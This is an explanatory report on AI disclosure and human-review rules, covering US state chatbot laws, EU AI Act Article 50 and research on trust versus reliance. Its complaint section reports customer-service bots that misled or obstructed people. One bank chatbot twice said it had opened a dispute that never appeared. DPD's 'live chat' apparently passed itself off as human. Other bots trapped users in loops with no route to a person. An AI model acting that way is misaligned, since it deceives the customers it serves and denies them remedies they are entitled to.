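# Does Telling People That AI Is Involved Change How They Rely on It and Whether They Can Get a Human Review?

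## What disclosure and human review are meant to do

Rules on AI disclosure require an organisation to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, or when a machine made what they are looking at. Rules on human contact and human review let people reach a member of staff or get a fresh decision from a person. These rules now affect many ordinary transactions. About 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The rules don't necessarily give people a real check on the machine, because an organisation can take every required step without changing any outcomes, a failure known as ritual compliance.

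### One disputed charge, four different duties

In June 2026, the Salt Lake City station KSL reported on a customer who said Apple had charged him twice (*Utah man says he can't get customer service from Apple*). Apple refused to refund the $35 and then rejected his appeal. He reached a supervisor who, by his account, agreed that the charge looked wrong but could not override the AI. Apple did not respond to KSL, so the report gives only his side.

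Four legal duties could bear on a dispute of this kind, and people often run them together.

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. In a support chat, it is usually a line at the top of the window. It would have given the Apple customer no information about whether the charge was correct.

A content label is a notice that AI made or altered a text, image, voice or video. It applies to the item, not the conversation, and matters most to people who later come across the item without knowing where it came from. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers the two kinds of notice in separate paragraphs, but one system can trigger both, for instance when a chatbot produces a picture during a chat. Content labels have little to do with refunds, and evidence on whether readers believe a labelled news article does not automatically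 apply to people arguing with a bot.

A human contact right entitles a person to reach a human instead of a bot, even if no one has made a decision yet. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

A right to human review entitles a person to have a human reconsider a decision that a machine made or shaped. In European law, the right usually applies when a decision is solely automated, meaning that it was made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful only if the human involved has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

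The Apple customer had human contact but, if his account is right, no human review. The supervisor apparently knew enough to doubt the charge and lacked only the authority to act. An official can also reopen a file and change the outcome without ever speaking to the applicant. Human contact and human review are therefore separate rights, and a law that grants one does not by itself grant the other.

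### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Disclosure is supposed to change what people do by changing what they think, so it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is what a person says or feels about how dependable a source is. Reliance is what a person does with AI output, above all whether they accept or reject it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, takes this distinction from the automation researchers Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but they can observe reliance directly in people's choices. One common measure of reliance is "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who prices a used bicycle at 100 dollars, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on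 150 has moved halfway and scores 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether the person did well. For that, researchers use appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these objectively, and stresses that high reliance on a highly accurate system can still be poor judgement. A person who accepts everything from such a system will usually be right, but only by complying with it, and will be wrong whenever it is.

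In a refund dispute, relying on the bot means accepting its refusal as final. A customer who has a valid claim but gives up has over-relied. One who spends a week fighting a correct refusal has under-relied, wasting their own time and that of the staff who handle the complaint. A notice that made everyone distrust the bot equally would help the first customer but hurt the second.

People may trust an AI less without relying on it less. The simplest reason is that they often have nowhere else to go. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI shallow and bad at mathematics and trusted human experts more, but they still turned to AI more often because it was available when the experts were not. One said that when stuck at 2 AM, "AI is my only option". A bank customer using a chat window after the phone lines have closed is in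 much the same position, though these interviews can't show how common the pattern is.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found a moderate link between trust and reliance. Participants who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more (a correlation of .425), and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants with lower trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained that they "had to check" what the AI claimed. Disclosure laws are meant to encourage this kind of checking, but the correlation was weak (−.29) and does not prove that lowering someone's trust would make them check.

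*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper gap between trust and reliance. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed some of them with an advisor, usually an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one condition, they rated a consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it on 61% of final trials. People learned to follow accurate assistants more than inaccurate ones only when the experimenters showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

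This is a problem for the idea of calibration, which means matching one's trust to how trustworthy a system is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on operators of automated systems in workplaces and industry. An operator can watch the same machine succeed and fail for months. A customer who uses a bank's bot twice a year can't observe it for that long, and usually has no independent answer to compare with the bot's.

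The notice also doesn't help people tell good answers from bad, because the words "you are chatting with an AI" are the same whether the next answer is right or wrong. Any improvement in appropriate reliance therefore has to come indirectly, through extra checking. Even warnings about reliability, which are more informative than a statement that the adviser is an AI, have had limited success. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment with 400 participants that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people became more confident after making poor reliance decisions.

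An organisation cannot learn from chat logs alone how well its own notice works. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, points out that these logs show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

### The chain the laws assume

Together, disclosure, contact and review rules assume a sequence of events. Each step can fail in its own way, and most of the failures below come from real complaints.

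1. **The organisation gives notice.** Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a collection of British consumers' stories, includes a customer of the courier DPD who says that its "live chat" never told him it was AI, while it assured him that it understood his concern.
2. **The person notices it.** People stop seeing messages that appear everywhere, a habit known as banner blindness.
3. **The person relies on the AI differently.** They check the bot's answer, or decline to treat its refusal as the last word.
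4. **The person can reach a human.** The CFPB describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats itself and offers no exit. One consumer, pursued for a debt he said he did not owe, tried to object through a chat that kept telling him to log in. He had no account.
5. **The person asks for a review, and the organisation registers the request.** Some chatbots recognise a dispute only from particular words, according to the CFPB. A customer who complained to the bureau had twice heard from a bank's chat service that it would open a dispute. Neither time did one appear in the system.
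6. **Someone really reconsiders the case.** An eBay seller told Resolver that the site had removed her listing for a grapefruit spoon under its knife policy. She appealed, and eBay quickly replied that the listing broke the rules and that she could appeal no further. She believed that AI had handled both stages.

Human review does not guarantee that a mistake will be corrected, because reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there are signs that it is wrong.

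These stories show that the breaks occur but are little evidence of how often, because people complain to a regulator when something has gone wrong, and Resolver had put out a call for stories. Still, even if four in five people got through each of the six steps, only about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would reach the end.

That figure is an illustration, and real cases are less orderly. Most people whom a bot has treated correctly don't need a review. Others ask for a human because the answer was bad, without having noticed any disclosure. The DPD customer got past the bot by telling it that it had already agreed to transfer him, but the person he reached did not give him adequate help. So the later steps can still work after a weak notice, but even a good notice doesn't help if those steps are missing. Different laws also cover different steps. A disclosure statute typically covers the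 first two and leaves the third to the person, while contact and review rights apply only from the fourth.

### Two reasons for telling people

One argument for requiring disclosure is that people who know they are dealing with AI will make better use of what it produces. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes this argument about chatbots in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Citing Recital 132 of the AI Act, it says the duty to disclose is meant to enable people to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust.

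A recital is a paragraph in a law's preamble that explains the law's aims. *Recital 132*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives "specific risks of impersonation or deception" as the reason to notify people and does not mention overreliance or trust. The instrumental aim is therefore the Commission's reading. That reading is sensible, since a deceived person is likely to misjudge what to rely on, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

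The recital's wording is closer to the other answer, that people should not be deceived about whom they are dealing with, whatever they then do. The Commission also allows for this view. Elsewhere in the guidelines it links transparency to personal autonomy and human dignity, and in its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), it refers to reducing deception and manipulation.

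Marchegiani (2024) develops the second view in detail in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*. She takes autonomy to mean acting according to one's own values, which requires true beliefs about the things that matter to the choice. She offers two tests for what matters. Under the intention test, a false belief undermines autonomy if the person needs to know the truth to do what they intend. For example, someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford fails to do what they meant to do. Under the materiality test, which she adapts from a British ruling on informed consent in medicine, information matters if a reasonable person in that position would take it into account.

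Marchegiani's main analogy is the "hi mum" fraud, in which a stranger texts a parent, pretends to be their child and asks for money. The parent pays a thief while trying to help their child. She argues that an undisclosed chatbot does something similar on a smaller scale. In her example, a customer named Smith stays patient and polite with a support agent because she thinks the agent is human and cares about their feelings. The agent is a chatbot, so her politeness doesn't serve its purpose. Smith might have typed the same words had she known, but Marchegiani holds that Smith's autonomy has still suffered because the reason she acted on was false.

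This argument can be disputed. Marchegiani acknowledges that some philosophers doubt that false beliefs undermine autonomy, and she assumes that they do without defending it. Misplaced courtesy also does much less harm than a stolen bank transfer. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Marchegiani's on grounds of dignity, discussing robots whose appearance involves deception and the Kantian requirement of "respect for humanity". It adds that people sometimes pay to be deceived, as in the sex industry. If so, the wrong lies in deceiving people who have not agreed to it, and a notice at the start of a conversation lets them decide whether to accept the pretence.

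The two views lead to different conclusions about the DPD customer. On the instrumental view, the missing notice did him hardly any harm, because he realized he was talking to a chatbot, argued with it and got past it without over-relying on it. But he also complained that the chat seemed designed to make users think they were talking to a real person, and on the second view that is a wrong in itself.

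Experiments can test only the instrumental answer. Researchers can tell a random half of participants that their advisor is an AI, give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and count which advice each group accepts. If both groups accept wrong advice equally often, the notice has not reduced over-reliance, at least in that setting. That result would not weaken the case against deception, which doesn't depend on disclosure changing behaviour. Data can support one of its premises, though. Marchegiani cites a sales experiment to show that customers treat a disclosed bot differently, which suggests that a reasonable person would want to know. Whether a company owes customers the truth is a moral question that experiments can't settle.

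A lawmaker who holds the second view could therefore keep a disclosure duty even if every experiment on it had negative results. But the notice would not then count as a safeguard against bad decisions, or as a substitute for a person with the power to change them.

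## When American law makes a chatbot say it is not human

In the United States, the rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human are mostly state laws. By the end of 2025, California, Utah, Maine and New York had laws requiring this in some circumstances. Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho and Connecticut followed in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to at least nine. Georgia may be a tenth, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, a guide to the Connecticut law, lists it among the states with hourly reminders for minors.

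These laws differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose. Some apply when the operator intends to deceive, some when the bot would mislead a reasonable person, and some when the user asks. Others apply regardless of these conditions. The trigger determines who gets a notice and what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove.

### Intent to deceive

California passed the first of these laws, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the operator is also trying to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. On that wording, a shop can give its bot a human name and a friendly manner without breaking the law, as long as what the bot tells customers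 about the goods is true.

Under California's SB 1001, an operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but the law sets no schedule for it. The law firm Akin Gump explained in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) that a "bot" is an automated online account whose posts or actions are substantially all made without a person, and that online platforms are exempt. Individuals have no right to sue under SB 1001. Regulators and plaintiffs could try the state's unfair competition law instead, and any penalty would have to come from that law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended SB 1001, stalled in committee that August.

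### Misleading a reasonable person

Maine does not require proof of intent. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The rule also covers "any other computer technology", so a business can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

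Maine's law took effect in September 2025. It doesn't specify when the notice must appear or whether the business must repeat it. A breach violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, which provides the remedies. The Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* describes enforcement through lawsuits by the state.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026, uses a similar test. If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice. The bill defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service.

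SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The operator must also tell these users that they are talking to an AI, even if a reasonable person would not be fooled. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed the three-hour reminders for everyone else and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

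Under SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If 10,000 users each proved injury from one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million.

Under a reasonable-person test, businesses don't have to disclose what is already obvious, but the operator is the first to judge what counts as obvious. The operator of an app advertised as an "AI friend" could plausibly decide that it misleads nobody and give adults no notice. The test also doesn't protect users who are confused when a reasonable person would not be, perhaps because of illness or age.

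### A question from the user

Under Utah's general rule, a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only if the consumer asks. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires the consumer to make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human. "Are you a real person?" should qualify, but "Do you ever sleep?" probably would not.

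This rule does little for people who don't suspect they are talking to a chatbot, because they have no reason to ask. Utah partly makes up for this with a safe harbour that protects a business from enforcement if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout. A cautious company may prefer this to relying on the bot to recognise every version of the question.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rule and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also order a business to pay the money it received through a violation to the people it injured. A business accused of breaking consumer law can't defend itself by arguing that the AI made the offending statement.

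### Duties that apply regardless

Utah has a stricter rule for people in licensed and state-certified occupations, who must disclose their use of generative AI without being asked if the interaction is "high-risk". High-risk interactions include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised medical, legal, financial or mental health advice that a person could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The provider must give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one begins. The same fines and safe harbour apply.

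Of the duties described here, this one comes closest to the European Commission's idea that disclosure should prevent overreliance, because it depends on how much is at stake in the advice. Utah's earlier version required disclosure across regulated occupations, but the 2025 amendments, as Alston & Bird explain, confined it to high-risk interactions. The duty also applies only to people in regulated occupations, so it would not cover an unlicensed wellness app. A separate Utah law requires mental health chatbots to make a disclosure before a user gets access to their features, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

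New York's companion law, in effect since 5 November 2025, applies to every user of a covered service, including adults who know they are talking to software. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, the law defines an AI companion as one that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

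The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of any interaction, though the operator need not give this opening notice more than once a day. It also requires a notice at least every three hours while an interaction continues. New York applies this three-hour interval to all users, while California applies the same interval only to known minors.

Under the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025), the attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 for each day of violation. Thirty days without notices could cost an operator $450,000. Users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

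New York's lawmakers were worried about people becoming attached to chatbots as well as mistaking them for humans. Assemblymember Alex Bores told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that people who know something is an AI can still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this growing attachment. The statute leaves open the empirical question of whether repeated reminders do this.

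### The laws of 2026

Washington took New York's approach and added to it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which the governor signed on 24 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give notice at the start and at least every three hours, or every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or the product is directed at minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice. Without such a rule, an operator could display an accurate notice while the chatbot claimed to be a real person.

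A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so the state and individuals can sue. Individuals can seek an injunction and actual damages, which a court may triple up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

Connecticut went back to the reasonable-person test. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as SB 5, requires operators to give notice if a companion could be mistaken for a human. They can keep a written notice visible throughout the conversation, or give one at the first interaction in any 24 hours and repeat it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, which start on 1 January 2027. Wiley gives October 2026, but that is the date for some other parts of the act.

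Starting in October 2027, SB 5 will also require employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are interacting with an automated employment tool, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the dates for several other state laws. Oregon's companion law starts on 1 January 2027 and lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. Nebraska's and Idaho's conversational AI laws, which resemble each other, both take effect on 1 July 2027. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, rather than requiring every bot to identify itself.

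### A support bot and a companion app

Suppose a clothes shop runs a support bot named Ellie. Ellie answers questions about deliveries and refunds, writes like a person, and keeps no memory of a customer after the chat ends. Another company sells subscriptions to a companion app that it advertises as AI. The app remembers past conversations and asks users about their feelings, and one user talks to it for seven hours.

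| Law | Ellie, the support bot | The companion app |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | No notice for an honest answer about a refund. Disclosure would protect the shop if it used Ellie's human identity to deceive customers and sell clothes. | No notice, unless the company hides the bot's identity to deceive users into buying something. |
| Maine | A clear notice, because a reasonable consumer might think Ellie is human. No repeat required. | Probably no notice, because the company makes it obvious that the companion is AI. |
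| Utah, general rule | A notice when a customer clearly asks. | A notice when a user clearly asks, if the chat is connected with a consumer transaction such as the subscription. |
| New York companion law | No notice, because Ellie does not simulate a relationship. | A notice at the start, after three hours and again after six. |

Of these four laws, only Maine's would give a customer in a refund dispute a notice they hadn't asked for. New York's gives three notices to someone who chose the product because it was an AI. The heaviest duties therefore fall on services where the user is likely to know already, while a person arguing about money with an unidentified support agent may hear nothing. (California's AB 1609, a law about reaching a human agent, also contains a disclosure duty.)

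The result can change if the shop makes Ellie friendlier. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray into the regulated 'companion' territory". If Ellie began to remember customers, ask about their divorces and console them over several months, Washington would require the opening notice and the three-hour reminders. It exempts customer service bots only if they don't combine a continuing relationship with outputs likely to provoke an emotional response. Connecticut would still exempt her if the shop used her only for customer service and did not market her as a companion. California's exclusion also depends on whether customer service is her only use, and a court might doubt that consoling people about their divorces counts as customer service.

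### Enforcement

There is little sign so far that anyone has enforced SB 1001, SB 243 or the New York companion law. Orrick and Wiley discuss the risk of penalties under state chatbot laws, but neither cites a case brought under any of these three. This is only weak evidence that the laws have gone unenforced, because the surveys are advice to companies rather than searches of court records, and regulators can settle matters without publicity.

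The most prominent state actions have relied on broader laws. In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits allege violations of state consumer protection laws and claim that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. A notice at the top of the chat that ChatGPT is an AI would not address those allegations.

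The same month, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), some characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A state investigation had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the business, particularly for the private conversations it holds, but did not claim that the company left out a required notice.

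The design of the disclosure laws may partly explain the lack of cases. Under SB 1001, a prosecutor would have to show what the operator intended, and a one-line disclosure would defeat the case. SB 243 is less than a year old, and a user would have to show that the violation injured them, which is harder than showing that a disclosure was missing. New York's law avoids both problems but depends on a single office to bring cases. Most operators may also be complying, since a notice is easy to add, but the lack of cases doesn't show whether they are following the law or neglecting it.

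### The free speech objection

Companies can object to these laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to censor it. A legislature that prescribes a message for every conversation is compelling speech. Anonymity is another possible ground for objection, especially in politics. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and someone who uses a bot to spread political satire could make a related argument.

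The usual reply is that the Constitution protects businesses' speech less when they are selling something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to warn that clients who lost might still owe costs. A state can require such factual, uncontroversial disclosures if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not burden the business too much. The statement "You are chatting with an AI" is true, hard to call controversial, and short enough that it should burden a business little.

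That reply is strongest for Maine, where the duty applies only in trade and only when a consumer might be fooled. It is weaker for the election half of SB 1001 because political speech gets more protection, though that half is narrow, covering only intentional deception.

New York's reminders are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The state can't easily claim to be preventing deception, because its stated concern is people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. It could argue that it is protecting their health, and some federal appeals courts accept purposes other than preventing deception. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that a notice California required from unlicensed pregnancy centres was probably unconstitutional, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical justification for it. Evidence on whether reminders work could therefore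 matter in court as well as to lawmakers.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could also set aside some of these duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override certain state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models". Rules about what a shop or a companion app must tell its users govern how a company uses a model, so they might well survive, depending on how Congress defined "development".

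A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on chatbot notices would depend on the exceptions in the final text.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, another federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would add its own disclosure requirement and ban AI companions for minors. Unless Congress overrides state laws, a company with users nationwide must follow each state's rules or adopt a single notice that satisfies them all.

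## What the EU AI Act requires people to be told

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers nearly all chatbots, whereas an American company has to work out which states' definitions its chatbot meets. The article has only seven paragraphs, so companies depend heavily on the 50 pages of guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026.

### Four duties

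Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
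| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing help, or changes that are not substantial |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | None beyond crime detection |
| 50(4) | Deployers who produce deepfakes or publish AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes responsibility for; a lighter rule for art and satire |

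All four requirements have an exception for AI systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime. For example, police may use an undercover AI agent without disclosing it, but people who call a public hotline to report a crime must be told if they are talking to an AI.

Only Article 50(1) requires identity disclosure. It puts the duty on the company that makes the chatbot, while the American laws mostly put it on the business that runs the chatbot. If the clothes shop with the support bot named Ellie operated in Ireland and had bought Ellie ready-made, the software company that sold it would have to build in the notice, and the shop would have no duty under Article 50(1). If the shop developed Ellie itself, or retrained someone else's system and launched it under the shop's name, the shop would become a provider and the duty would fall on it.

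This arrangement lets one vendor fix the notice for hundreds of shops at once. It helps less when a shop hides the vendor's notice. The Commission expects providers to keep people informed throughout a system's life, whoever deploys it, but a vendor may not know how each shop has changed the chat window. EU consumer law could still apply to the shop, because it bans misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a service.

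These duties also apply to open-source systems. They do not apply to systems whose only purpose is scientific research, so researchers can test whether people mistake a talking AI for a human without telling them it is an AI. The exclusion ends once a company also uses the system with customers, so a European retailer could not lawfully withhold the notice from a random half of its customers to measure the notice's effect.

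### Which systems have to identify themselves

The Commission breaks Article 50(1) into four elements, and a system has to meet all of them.

The EU AI Act's disclosure requirement applies only to AI systems, which don't include out-of-office emails or simple rule-based replies. Maine's law is broader and also covers simpler software.

The provider must also intend the AI system to interact, meaning that information or actions pass in both directions. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI can start the exchange. Spam filters and gates that recognise faces do not interact in this sense.

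The interaction must be direct. If a member of staff uses an AI tool to help write to a customer, the customer is interacting with the member of staff. The system must also interact with people, including employees and professional users, and not only with other machines.

Article 50(1) covers only AI that interacts directly with people, so it doesn't apply to AI that makes decisions out of their sight. If a shop's staff enter refund claims into a scoring system and customers see only the outcome, Article 50(1) doesn't require that the customers be told about the AI, even though it may have decided whether they get their money back. A separate duty in Article 26(11) covers decisions about people, but only those involving systems the Act classes as high-risk.

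### When AI is too obvious to mention

A provider can omit the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are interacting with AI. The test comes from EU consumer law, which uses a similar "average consumer" standard to judge whether advertising is misleading.

To apply it, the provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target market. It then asks how well informed and careful an average member of that audience would be. A tool that only professional programmers can use has a well-informed audience. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the provider has to assume less knowledge and care.

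A provider relying on the exception must be able to show that the AI is obvious, and the Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It doesn't accept that people will recognise a chatbot merely because they know that chatbots exist. Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants for professional developers, diagnostic tools for trained health staff, and computer-controlled characters in single-player video games. Helpdesk chatbots don't qualify, because users may think a person wrote the replies, so Ellie needs a notice.

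It is less clear whether the exception for obvious AI covers a companion app advertised as an "AI friend." The Commission says a provider can't use the exception if its system is open to the general public and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Nearly every consumer app is open to such people.

The Commission's guidelines seem to go further than the wording of the Act. An average-person test can normally be met even if a few people are confused, whereas the Commission's version comes close to requiring that nobody in the likely audience could be confused. This protects users whom an average-person test leaves out, but the guidelines are not binding, and a company could argue in court that the average user of an "AI friend" knows it is an AI. Even if the company won, consumer law may still require it to disclose the AI before the customer signs a contract,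 whether or not it is obvious.

### What the notice has to look like

Providers can choose the format of the notice, but it must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction with the system. "Clear" means that people can notice and understand it, and "distinguishable" means that it stands apart from the surrounding material. For example, providers can disclose that the system is an AI in a chatbot's first message or at the start of a voice call. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice.

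The Commission also lists methods that are not enough by themselves:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, the product documentation or the web address
- a watermark or other mark that only software can read
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like portrait that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots)

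"Hi, I'm Ellie, your shopping assistant" would therefore not meet the requirement, because a shop assistant is ordinarily a person, but "Hi, I'm Ellie, an AI system" should. The chatbot that a DPD customer complained about would also have needed a clearer disclosure than the name "live chat".

A notice can meet all these requirements and still go unread. The Commission acknowledges the risk of "banner blindness" and asks providers to keep notices proportionate, but Article 50 doesn't require providers to measure how many people notice them.

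### Reminders, direct questions and agents

The Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. It expects reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with vulnerable people, chats in which users may be distressed, and relationships with AI companions. It also expects them for subjects on which people are more likely to be misled, such as financial advice, insurance, legal help, health and complaints handling.

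The last of these differs from the American laws, whose reminder duties fall mainly on companion apps. A customer disputing a charge with Ellie might be due a reminder in Ireland but not in New York. The Commission sets no interval between reminders, whereas New York sets a limit of three hours. A European provider therefore has to judge how often to remind people, and a regulator may later disagree.

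The system must also identify itself as an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about this. In the EU, a customer who asks Ellie whether she ever sleeps should get an honest answer, though Utah's general rule would probably not require one.

The Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or buying goods, must name the person they are acting for as well as identify themselves as AI. If a man's agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the employee who answers should learn that the caller is an AI and whose booking it is.

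Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission says they should design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could store proof of an agent's identity and authority, since an agent's statements about itself are easy to fake.

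The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the other duties. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission adds the naming duty because people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the result. That makes sense for a contract, but someone who uses an agent to compare prices may have good reasons to stay anonymous, as they could if they phoned the shop themselves.

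### When a person's involvement removes the duty

Two of the four duties fall away if a human does enough of the work.

Under Article 50(1), a service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose which ones are AI-generated, unless the humans who are the customer's main contacts have "properly reviewed and sent" them. The Commission warns companies not to avoid disclosure by arguing that a person could have stepped in when no one actually reviewed the reply.

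The exemption fits both usual reasons for disclosure reasonably well. If a competent employee has checked the answer, the customer has less need to be wary of it. The company also has not deceived the customer about having a human to talk to. Marchegiani's customer Smith stays polite for the sake of the agent's feelings. Her politeness would not be wasted if an employee read her messages and answered them with AI help.

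Article 50(4) has a similar exemption for published text on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The deployer may omit the label only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, including at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without real engagement, and an editorial policy that nobody applies do not count.

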